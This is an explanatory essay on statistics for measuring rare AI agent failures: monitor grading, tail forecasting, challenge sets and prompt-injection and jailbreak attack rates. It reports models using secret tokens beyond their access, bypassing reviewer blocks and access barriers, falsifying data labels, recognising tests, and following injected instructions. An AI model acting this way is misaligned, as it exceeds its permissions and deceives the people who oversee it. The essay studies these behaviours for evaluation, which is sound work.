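The company will almost never see a monthly loss close to the average of $2.85 per task. About nine months out of ten have no level 4 failure, and the loss in those months is around $0.85 per task. In a month with one level 4 failure, the loss is almost $21 per task. To estimate the average to within a standard error of 10%, the company would need about 41 years of data, even if every level 4 failure cost exactly $2 million. Real costs would vary, so the company would need even more data.

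A full year has a 30% chance of passing without a level 4 failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound would then be 2.5 such failures per million tasks, or $5 per task at $2 million per failure. The expected loss per task could be anywhere from $0.85 to $5.85. A company should publish that range, along with the number of failures at each level and the number of tasks. Leaving level 4 out of the sum would give a steadier figure but ignore most of the harm.

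The number of tasks is essential because ten leaks in 100,000 tasks is 100 times the rate of ten leaks in 10 million. Pan, Hong and Xie note that reports of AI incidents often give a count without recording how much the system was used.

Some protections work even if nobody knows the failure rate. For example, requiring a person to approve every grant of payroll access limits the damage from level 4 failures, whether the agent would cause one a year or one a decade.

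### Severe actions in a simulated deployment

OpenAI reports rates of misaligned behaviour by severity for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had each model write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then reviewed the new turn, including the model's written reasoning, and graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

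Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

OpenAI's highest severity level, 4, is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so it depends on the model's apparent purpose rather than the damage. A careless deletion of valuable data could do more harm than a minor step in such a plan and still receive a lower grade. Anyone who wants to calculate expected loss would have to regrade the cases by damage.

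| Result on 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| 95% interval for severity 3 or above | 0.106% to 0.169% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound for severity 4 | 0.0055% | 0.0055% |

The intervals and bounds are calculated from OpenAI's counts. Astra received 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Because both models worked on the same tasks, a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval, but it requires knowing on how many tasks both models received a flag.

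Mild flags outnumber severe ones by more than 200 to 1 for Astra. If OpenAI had published only a combined rate, readers would have seen a fall of about 30% and learned almost nothing about severe behaviour. Even separate rates for each severity level don't show every change. For example, flags for searching for credentials became more common.

The absence of severity 4 flags is weaker evidence. The upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000 for both models, so a million similar tasks could still produce about 55 such flags. The simulation may also be poorly suited to detecting broader plans, because Astra wrote only the last turn of each conversation and could not have started a plan earlier.

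A judge comparing simulated turns with the originals mistook Astra's simulated turn for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. That makes the comparison between the models more credible, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI presents the results mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use Codex differently.

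Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is less than 10%. When a category has no cases, they add half a case to the count so that they can calculate ratios. A count of zero in 100,000 conversations then becomes a rate of 1 in 200,000, but the true rate could be higher, with a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000, six times as high. Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than sampling error. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of one rare behaviour by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation differed from real use.

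The Astra system card also reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation clearly made a difference. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 for that scenario. The bound doesn't apply to data falsification in other work, because all the runs used variations of one situation. Apollo also found frequent signs that Astra recognised that it was being tested, and it does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

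### Grader errors at low rates

A grader that is right 99.9% of the time can still be too inaccurate to measure a rare failure. Suppose 50 of the office agent's 100,000 monthly tasks contain a severe failure. The automatic grader flags 90% of the real failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
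| Harmless tasks | 100 | 99,850 | 99,950 |
| All tasks | 145 | 99,855 | 100,000 |

About 69% of the flags are false, and the flag rate is nearly three times the true rate of severe failures. If a new version of the agent halved the number of severe failures, the number of flags would fall by only about 16%, from 145 to about 122.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them:

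true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the office agent, this gives (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05%, which is correct. But the false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely enough. If people checked 10,000 harmless tasks and the grader had flagged 10 of them, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected estimate could then be anything from zero to 108 severe failures a month.

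Having people review all 145 flags is much better, because it removes the false alarms and leaves 45 confirmed failures. Missed failures are harder to find. If the company checked 3,000 unflagged tasks and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures would be 1 in 1,000, or about 100 a month, which is twice the number of severe failures that actually occur. The company can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches, although real failures may be subtler than invented ones.

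These errors affect the comparison between Astra and Sol in opposite directions. If 16 of each model's severity 3 flags were false alarms, the true counts would be 18 for Astra and 57 for Sol, a reduction of 68% instead of 53%. If instead the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30%.

There is some reason to suspect that the monitor's recall is lower for Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's, and that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions generally performed worse on Astra. But to account for the whole difference in flags, the monitor's recall for Astra would have to be less than half its recall for Sol. The evidence still favours Astra, though the margin is less certain than the counts alone suggest. The upper bound for severity 4 is also a bound on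 the rate of flags. If the monitor misses half of severity 4 actions, the bound on their true rate doubles to about 1 in 9,000.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

The company can make rare failures easier to measure by sampling more of the tasks where they are most likely, then weighting the results to reflect how common those tasks are in normal use, as with the rare segments earlier. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Kim and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were heavily concentrated. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

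The method starts by sampling all versions equally. It then makes names and numbers that appear in failures more likely to be selected, and repeats the process before making the final estimate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain random sampling for the same precision. The reduction was smaller elsewhere, at about 4 to 16 times for another model and problem. The method also showed a 2.4-fold difference in failure rates between two models that both scored above 99.9% on the same problem.

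However, Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to measure. Their method needs some failures to work, so it can refine the estimate for a known rare failure but offers little help with one that nobody has found. Requests to an office agent also vary in many more ways than the numbers in a mathematics problem.

Another approach changes the model rather than the tasks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model to make harmful answers more frequent, then corrects for the change. With 500 samples, the method can estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query when that chance is around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

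A third approach works in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, and search near them for prompts that produce worse ones. They estimate the probability that a random prompt reaches the final threshold by multiplying the fractions that pass each stage. For example, if a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages and half of those remaining reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000.

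Eshra and colleagues used this method to measure how likely 12 models were to give excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into strings of words and word fragments, not from users. They therefore describe the probabilities as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. These probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

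### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

A developer may test a model on thousands of requests before millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate risks at the larger scale before any failure has appeared. The method starts from the fact that a request that has produced only safe answers can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability.

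The method estimates this probability, p, for each request in a test set and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. The method extends that line to make forecasts for rarer requests.

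For example, the company might test 1,000 requests to the office agent and find that the riskiest 1 in 100 each have at least a 0.01% chance of leaking private data, while the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If p is the chance of a leak, −ln p is 9.2 for the first threshold and 6.9 for the second. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 6.9/9.2, or 0.75.

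| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Chance of a leak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The riskiest of a month's 100,000 requests would therefore have a roughly 2% chance of causing a leak. The total risk can be much higher because small chances add up. If each of the 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

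Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote the requests. For versions of Claude from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a bell curve. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

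Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from a model's internal probabilities in a single pass. A smaller test sampled complete answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were right three times out of four.

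In a further test, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job it is doing. They forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make it choose a harmful action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

Agents are harder to test this way. A leak may result from a long series of actions, so the company often has no single sentence whose probability it can look up. Running each of 1,000 requests 100 times would take as many runs as the office agent performs in a month, and would still rarely catch a leak from a given request that causes one in 10,000 runs.

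The main objection is that the forecast depends on the shape of a tail nobody has observed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates two assumptions behind the forecast. The first is that the line stays straight as requests become rarer; if the true curve bends upwards, the forecast will be too low. The second is that the test set contains the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures.

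A violation of the second assumption can be impossible to see in the test data. If 1 in 10,000 requests to the office agent concerns the account of someone who has just been dismissed, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such requests, while a month of real use will contain about ten. A line fitted to a test set without these requests describes only the other requests, however well it fits.

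Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of error on real chatbot prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to show a large error, but it involved only an eightfold increase in the number of prompts. Forecasts by Jones and colleagues were usually not too low, perhaps because a single model wrote all their requests for a given substance, which made the test set more representative than a sample of real prompts would be.

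Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and did not test changes in the kinds of request. A developer going from thousands of tests to billions of uses must extrapolate much further. It can test the line by fitting it to 1,000 requests and comparing the forecast with the next 10,000, but a good match would not prove that the line stays straight for another five orders of magnitude. A forecast should therefore appear beside the rule-of-three bound, with the number of requests tested and the size of the extrapolation. The bound needs no assumption about the tail's shape, but it also depends on a representative sample.

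Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Training it with a fixed division of the test data and no safeguard against added risk made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

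## Adversarial challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of test inputs selected or written because they are likely to make systems fail. A company that cannot wait for failures to turn up in ordinary requests can look for inputs that cause them and keep those inputs for testing agents.

A challenge set differs from a hard segment in how its tasks are chosen. A task belongs to a segment because of what the user asked for, so tasks can be sorted into it without running the agent, and those the agent handles well stay in. The office agent succeeds at only 40% of account and permission changes, and that rate describes a kind of task that comes up 1,000 times a month. A set of 500 account changes chosen because the agent got them wrong doesn't represent any such stream of work. Unless the company knows each task's chance of being selected, it also can't weight the results to estimate performance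 in normal use.

### Four ways to select the inputs

| Kind of set | How an input gets in | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier failures | A previous model got it wrong | 500 tasks that the last version failed |
| Model in the loop | A writer tries inputs on a model and keeps those that it fails | Staff reword refund requests until the agent makes a mistake |
| Template | It fits a pattern aimed at one suspected weakness | 200 requests in which two customers have the same name |
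| Adaptive attack | An attacker responds to the model's answers during the test | Hired testers have a day to obtain a payroll file |

The GPT-6 Astra system card includes tests of all these kinds. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult real conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well. It tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. It also has a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help a model would normally refuse. OpenAI produced them by telling attacker models to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models.

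One of OpenAI's template tests starts every task just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the agent's actions, and the agent fails if it tries to bypass the block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra in none. In the adaptive test, attackers converse with the model and change their approach based on its replies.

Scores on earlier failures can overstate improvement, because some of those failures were bad luck. Version A of the office agent, which fails a fifth of its recurring reports at random, would pass 80% of its own failures on a second try. If the company released an unchanged copy of A under a new name, its score on the failure set would rise from 0% to 80%. To avoid counting this luck as improvement, the company should also rerun the old version on the set.

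A template set is the most like a segment of the four, because the tester keeps every input that fits the pattern, including those the agent handles correctly. If two customers share a name in 0.5% of logged refund requests, the company can use that share to weight the template's result in the overall average, provided the tester's requests resemble real ones. Results from the other three kinds of set have no obvious weight in that average.

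### Why any imperfect model can score zero

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explained why a low score on a challenge set may say almost nothing about a model's ability. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every model makes errors on some possible inputs.
2. Somebody can collect those inputs and discard the rest.
3. The model scores 0% on the resulting set.
4. Models that resemble it will also score very low, whatever their ability.
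5. The absolute score on such a set is therefore no measure of what a model can do.

The office agent fails 3,900 tasks a month, and a far better agent might fail 39. If each agent fails those tasks every time it tries them, each scores 0% on a set made from its own failures, although the office agent fails 100 times as many tasks.

People would do no better under the same rule. Many questions in language tests call for a judgement, and the "correct" answer is whatever most annotators chose. Bowman pointed out that even a careful, well-qualified annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, so someone could collect those questions into a set on which that annotator scores 0%.

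The argument is sound, but it applies fully only when the selection rule guarantees failure. A stronger model can still score above zero on inputs that a tester filtered with a weaker one. Bowman accepted this but warned that the filter can still distort the score by any amount. A tester who generates inputs from a template doesn't require the agent to fail on them. A single failure on a valid input still proves that the agent can fail in that way, which may be all an engineer needs to know before fixing it.

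Bowman mainly objected to how other researchers cited these scores. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) tests whether one sentence follows from another. The people who wrote its examples tried each one on a model and had an incentive to find ones it got wrong. Talmor and colleagues cited ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, and Hidey and colleagues cited them to show that numerical reasoning is difficult. Neither passage mentioned how the examples had been chosen. Bender and colleagues used results on another adversarially selected dataset to argue that language models do not understand language at all. All three papers made claims about language in general based on scores from examples chosen for their difficulty.

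Such citations also go out of date. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test so that they misled the leading models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 another model scored 89 and 69. A 2020 paper nevertheless cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained language models, and found that none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

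Some researchers may stress weaknesses in the hope of discouraging harmful uses of AI. Bowman thought this would backfire. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe people who call it incapable, and may then ignore the same people when they correctly warn that it treats some groups unfairly.

The models in these examples are long obsolete, but the argument does not depend on them. It also means that inputs chosen because they defeated one generation of models may be easy for the next, so an old challenge set can make a newer model look robust when nobody has looked for that model's own weaknesses. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests that appeared in its earlier system cards because recent models score near the maximum on them.

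### How the model used for selection affects the ranking

A challenge set might still show which of two models is better, even if the absolute scores mean little. Bowman treated this as a separate question and studied it with Phang, Chen and colleagues in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using four language tests and 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text, removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more examples dropped out. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

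Filtering with stronger models produced harder sets. On one test of sentence inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The models' ranking also changed from one filtered set to another, so which model came first depended partly on which had done the filtering.

When the filter used the same underlying model as the system under test, that system usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues note that much of the general reshuffling could be noise, because a few answers can change the order once every model is close to guessing. Noise is a poor explanation for the drop in the model used for selection, since it would move some models up as well as others down.

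The filter also favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed. Some of these may have been difficult and others ambiguous or mislabelled, but the study could not separate these causes. Comparisons between models on such a set depend largely on its most disputed answers.

There is less evidence on inputs written by people. In ANLI's second and third rounds, people wrote inputs to fool RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Only two of the 18 models had been used to create any of the datasets, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. They advised testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that helped create it.

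The office agent's owner could make the same mistake when choosing a supplier. Suppose its present agent and a rival supplier's agent each fail 4% of tasks, each agent fails the same tasks every time, and the two agents' failures are unrelated. On a challenge set made from the present agent's failures, the present agent scores 0% and the rival 96%. The company would switch suppliers without reducing its failure rate. If the agents shared half of their failures, the rival would still score 50% and the present agent 0%.

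OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set from 2026 has a similar bias. Sol and GPT-5.5 refuse less often on this set than Astra does, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Some of Astra's lead therefore comes from how the set was built. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. These prompts are a good test of whether Astra has merely learned to resist familiar attackers, but they still put the older models at a disadvantage if that attacker also targeted them.

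The adaptive test is fairer because the attackers respond to each model's own answers. Astra also improved on its predecessors in this test, where OpenAI used held-out attackers that differed considerably from those used in training. So the improvement is probably real, although the fixed set is a poor measure of its size.

Repeatedly revising a test can introduce the same bias, even if no one filters the examples. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test to provoke unwanted behaviour from an agent that comes across a message board full of improper instructions during a browsing task. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. If the designers kept the changes that made Sol misbehave, they tuned the test to Sol's weaknesses, and a version tuned to Astra could narrow the gap.

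OpenAI wrote some of its tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have trained on them. In one of these tests, an agent meets a barrier, such as an access-denied message, and fails if it looks for a way around it. Sol failed in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning effort and Astra in 19%. But OpenAI could still have designed the test around faults it already knew Sol had.

### When an attacker chooses the input

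Bowman's argument concerns ability. For security, somebody could accept every step of it and still hold that the challenge result is the number that matters:

1. An attacker chooses what to send, and chooses inputs that seem likely to work.
2. Logs show only what people had reason to send in the past, so an attack that has never appeared could arrive a thousand times next week.
3. Past frequency therefore sets no upper limit on future frequency.
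4. The company should therefore judge security by how often attacks succeed when somebody makes them, which a challenge set can measure and a sample of ordinary requests cannot.

Attackers choose their inputs, but within limits. They need access, time and money, and they may not know which model or safeguards they face. When applied to logs, the rule of three puts an upper bound on the rate of a failure only among requests like those logged, and a person who has just found a working attack will send different requests.

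The conclusion goes too far, because the harm also depends on how many attacks arrive:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × success rate per attempt

Suppose the company has two versions of the office agent. On the same set of attacks, 2% of attempts succeed against the old version and 0.2% against the new one. The company doesn't know how many attempts occur in real use, so it tries a range of values for its 100,000 tasks a month.

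| Tasks that contain an attack | Attempts a month | Successes a month, old version | Successes a month, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |

With the old version, the company could suffer one successful attack in about 42 years or 20 in a month, and the 2% does not narrow this range. However, the new version has a tenth as many successful attacks in every row, so the company can choose between the versions without knowing how many attacks it will face. The choice is safe as long as real attacks resemble those in the test and attackers treat the two versions alike. Attackers may treat them differently, since an agent attracts more attempts once it is known to be easy to fool.

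Other decisions need only a rough estimate of how often attacks are attempted. Suppose the new version costs $10,000 a month more to run and each successful attack costs $100,000. The new version lowers an attempt's chance of success by 1.8 percentage points, which saves an average of $1,800 per attempt. It is worth the extra cost if the company expects more than about 5.6 attempts a month, or one in every 18,000 tasks. Even if last month's logs contain only one attempt, the company should hesitate to keep the old version, because an attacker could make many more in an afternoon.

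The attacker-choice argument is a good reason to run challenge tests and to prefer the agent that does better on them, though it doesn't support using a success rate against attacks to forecast breaches.

Bowman's point about selection also still holds. If the testers keep only the attacks that worked on the office agent, the success rate of attacks in the set is 100%, and it would also be 100% for a much more secure agent tested on only the attacks that had worked on it. The rate becomes informative when the testers decide in advance how much effort the attackers may use and also count the failed attempts.

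### Attack success at k attempts

The attack success rate at k attempts fixes the effort in this way. It is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves at least once when allowed k tries at each. A goal is a specific harmful result, such as getting the office agent to send the payroll file to an outside address. If q is the chance that one attempt achieves a given goal, and the attempts are independent, then

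attack success at k = average of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ over all goals

This is pass@k with the attacker making the attempts. It equals 1 minus the defender's pass^k, because the agent has to resist every attempt. OpenAI scores its adaptive jailbreak test this way. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

A per-query average is the mean of q, so it doesn't depend on how many times an attacker tries. Two agents with the same average can differ greatly against a persistent attacker. Suppose the security team has 100 goals. Against version D of the office agent, each attempt at any goal has a 2% chance of success. Against version E, attempts at two of the goals always succeed, and attempts at the other 98 always fail.

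| Attempts allowed | Attack success, D | Attack success, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

E looks much safer at 15 or 100 attempts, and it is also easier to repair because the company has two specific holes to close. But the rate at k attempts is an average over goals, and an attacker can choose which goal to pursue. An attacker who knows about the two holes and would be satisfied with achieving any of the 100 goals will succeed against E on the first attempt. The company should therefore also look at the results for each goal.

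The right k depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 10,000 companies gets one try at each, so the per-query average is the better guide. A patient attacker with one target may get hundreds of tries. If the company blocks an account after five suspicious requests, k = 5 is reasonable for attacks by users, but not for attacks hidden in incoming mail, where each message can come from a new address.

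The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can underestimate or overestimate attackers' success when they are not. Attackers who learn from each refusal will do better than it predicts, while an attack that the agent has resisted ten times may be one that it will always resist. Measuring success over actual sequences of k attempts avoids the assumption, but it requires more testing and the result applies only to the attackers who took part.

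### Published prompt-injection rates

A prompt injection is an attempt to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI tests for both with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. OpenAI also uses a benchmark of 1,810 curated attacks from competitions organised by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer control, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments.

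The Astra card gives Astra's figures and Sol's Gray Swan figure. Sol's rates against GPT-Red come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Test | Unit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct attacks | Attack success per query | about 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Attack success per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
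| Gray Swan, indirect attacks | Attack success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI reports the GPT-Red results as robustness, so Astra's 0.21% appears in the card as 99.79%. This does not conflict with the 8.5% attack success reported for the same model, because the 99.79% is a rate per query and the 8.5% allows 15 attempts at each goal.

Repeated attempts explain only part of the difference. If every goal had a 0.21% chance of success on each independent attempt, 15 attempts at each would achieve 3.1% of them. The figure would be lower if the same average risk were spread unevenly between goals. The rest of the gap to 8.5% must come from differences between the tests, such as stronger attacks or different tasks. For Sol, the same calculation gives a maximum of 44%, well above the 27.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, so there is no fixed rule for converting one test's results into the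 other's.

The Gray Swan figure does put bounds on the average success rate of a single attack on Astra in that benchmark. If attempts are independent, the rate is between 0.6% and 8.5%. It is 0.6% if every goal is equally vulnerable, and 8.5% if attacks on the vulnerable goals always succeed. For Sol, the range is 2.1% to 27.0%.

The tests also give different estimates of how much Astra has improved. The success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's own test and by a factor of about 3 on Gray Swan's. Allowing many attempts can shrink the measured improvement, especially if the remaining weaknesses are concentrated in a few goals. A more worrying explanation is that Astra may have become best at resisting the kind of attacker used in OpenAI's test, because OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist prompt injection. Gray Swan's result is the safer guide to how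 Astra would handle unfamiliar attackers, though OpenAI measured it on a version with safeguards enabled.

The 1,810 attacks make the Gray Swan result look more precise than it is. The rate is an average over the behaviours that attackers tried to cause, and many attacks may aim at the same behaviour. The standard error of Astra's rate would be at most 0.7 percentage points if there were 1,810 independent goals, but could be as high as 3.9 points if there were only 50. Even with 50 goals, the 18.5-point gap between Astra and Sol would be unlikely to be due to chance.

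The attacker can affect an attack success rate as much as the model does. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in the same set of environments, which GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. It also warns of cases in which Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. A buyer can use the comparison to choose between the two Claude models, but not to rank Opus 5.5 against Astra. That would require testing both models against the same attackers, with the same number of attempts and comparable safeguards.

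VentureBeat credits Anthropic with making prompt injection measurable for companies by publishing separate success rates for four settings in which agents work. It contrasts this with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, which did not separate the settings or show how the rates changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI's newer card does show Gray Swan results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat thinks that security leaders can now base purchases on rates like Anthropic's. Such rates can help them choose between products that were given the same test, but the expected number of breaches also depends on how often attackers try. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

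### Graders and adversarial outputs

When an attack's goal is an action, such as sending a file, a program can often check whether the action happened. Jailbreak tests usually require judging whether text is harmful, and most researchers use another language model for that.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents evidence that such judges are much less reliable on attacked models than their usual validation suggests. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, collected outputs that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. They compared four other judges with the human labels on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time. Many judges did little better than that. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the time on another model's.

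These outputs are a challenge set for judges, because the researchers kept only text that a first judge had marked as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly, so accuracy over all outputs would be higher. The selection weakens the finding about attack success rates less, because the flagged outputs are the ones that count as successful attacks. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) harmful, although the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs appear to be swapped in the paper.

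False alarms inflate measured attack success more when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose the office agent resists every attack, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its refusals as harmful. If the testers count a goal as achieved once the judge flags one attempt, the measured attack success rate is 14% at 15 attempts and 63% at 100, although the true rate is zero. This effect may explain why, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack can try each request up to 10,000 times, which gives it many chances to trigger a false alarm.

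The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. If the judge's flags give a 60% success rate and its precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 24%. This correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged output. When several outputs for the same goal are flagged, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher, and the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs before concluding that an attack worked.

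A panel of judges is not a dependable alternative, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers also provide a smaller benchmark of 41 requests on which judges do better, averaging 70% accuracy. They chose those requests for the judges' accuracy on these same outputs, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. A test restricted to easily recognised harms could also miss subtler ones.

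People did not label any outputs that the first judge had marked safe, so the study cannot show how many successful attacks the judges missed. It also covers older open models that produce text, and agents whose actions leave a record should be easier to grade. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and judged whether the model was trying to help, regardless of whether its instructions would have worked. A success rate based on their labels is therefore still higher than the rate at which attackers obtained something useful.

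## Whether challenge-set results predict failure rates in use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures for how often GPT-5.5 produces harassment. On the company's challenging prompts, the model scored 0.822, which means 17.8% of its responses broke the harassment policy. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break it. The rate on challenging prompts is more than 300 times the estimate for ordinary use.

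Most of the gap comes from the different denominators. The 17.8% is a share of responses to conversations that OpenAI collected because its existing models handled them badly. The 0.056% is a share of all responses in a sample of traffic, most of which has nothing to do with harassment. If GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of such hard cases and never anywhere else, hard cases would have to make up about one turn in 320 to produce a 0.056% rate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows their real share, so readers cannot calculate one figure from the other.

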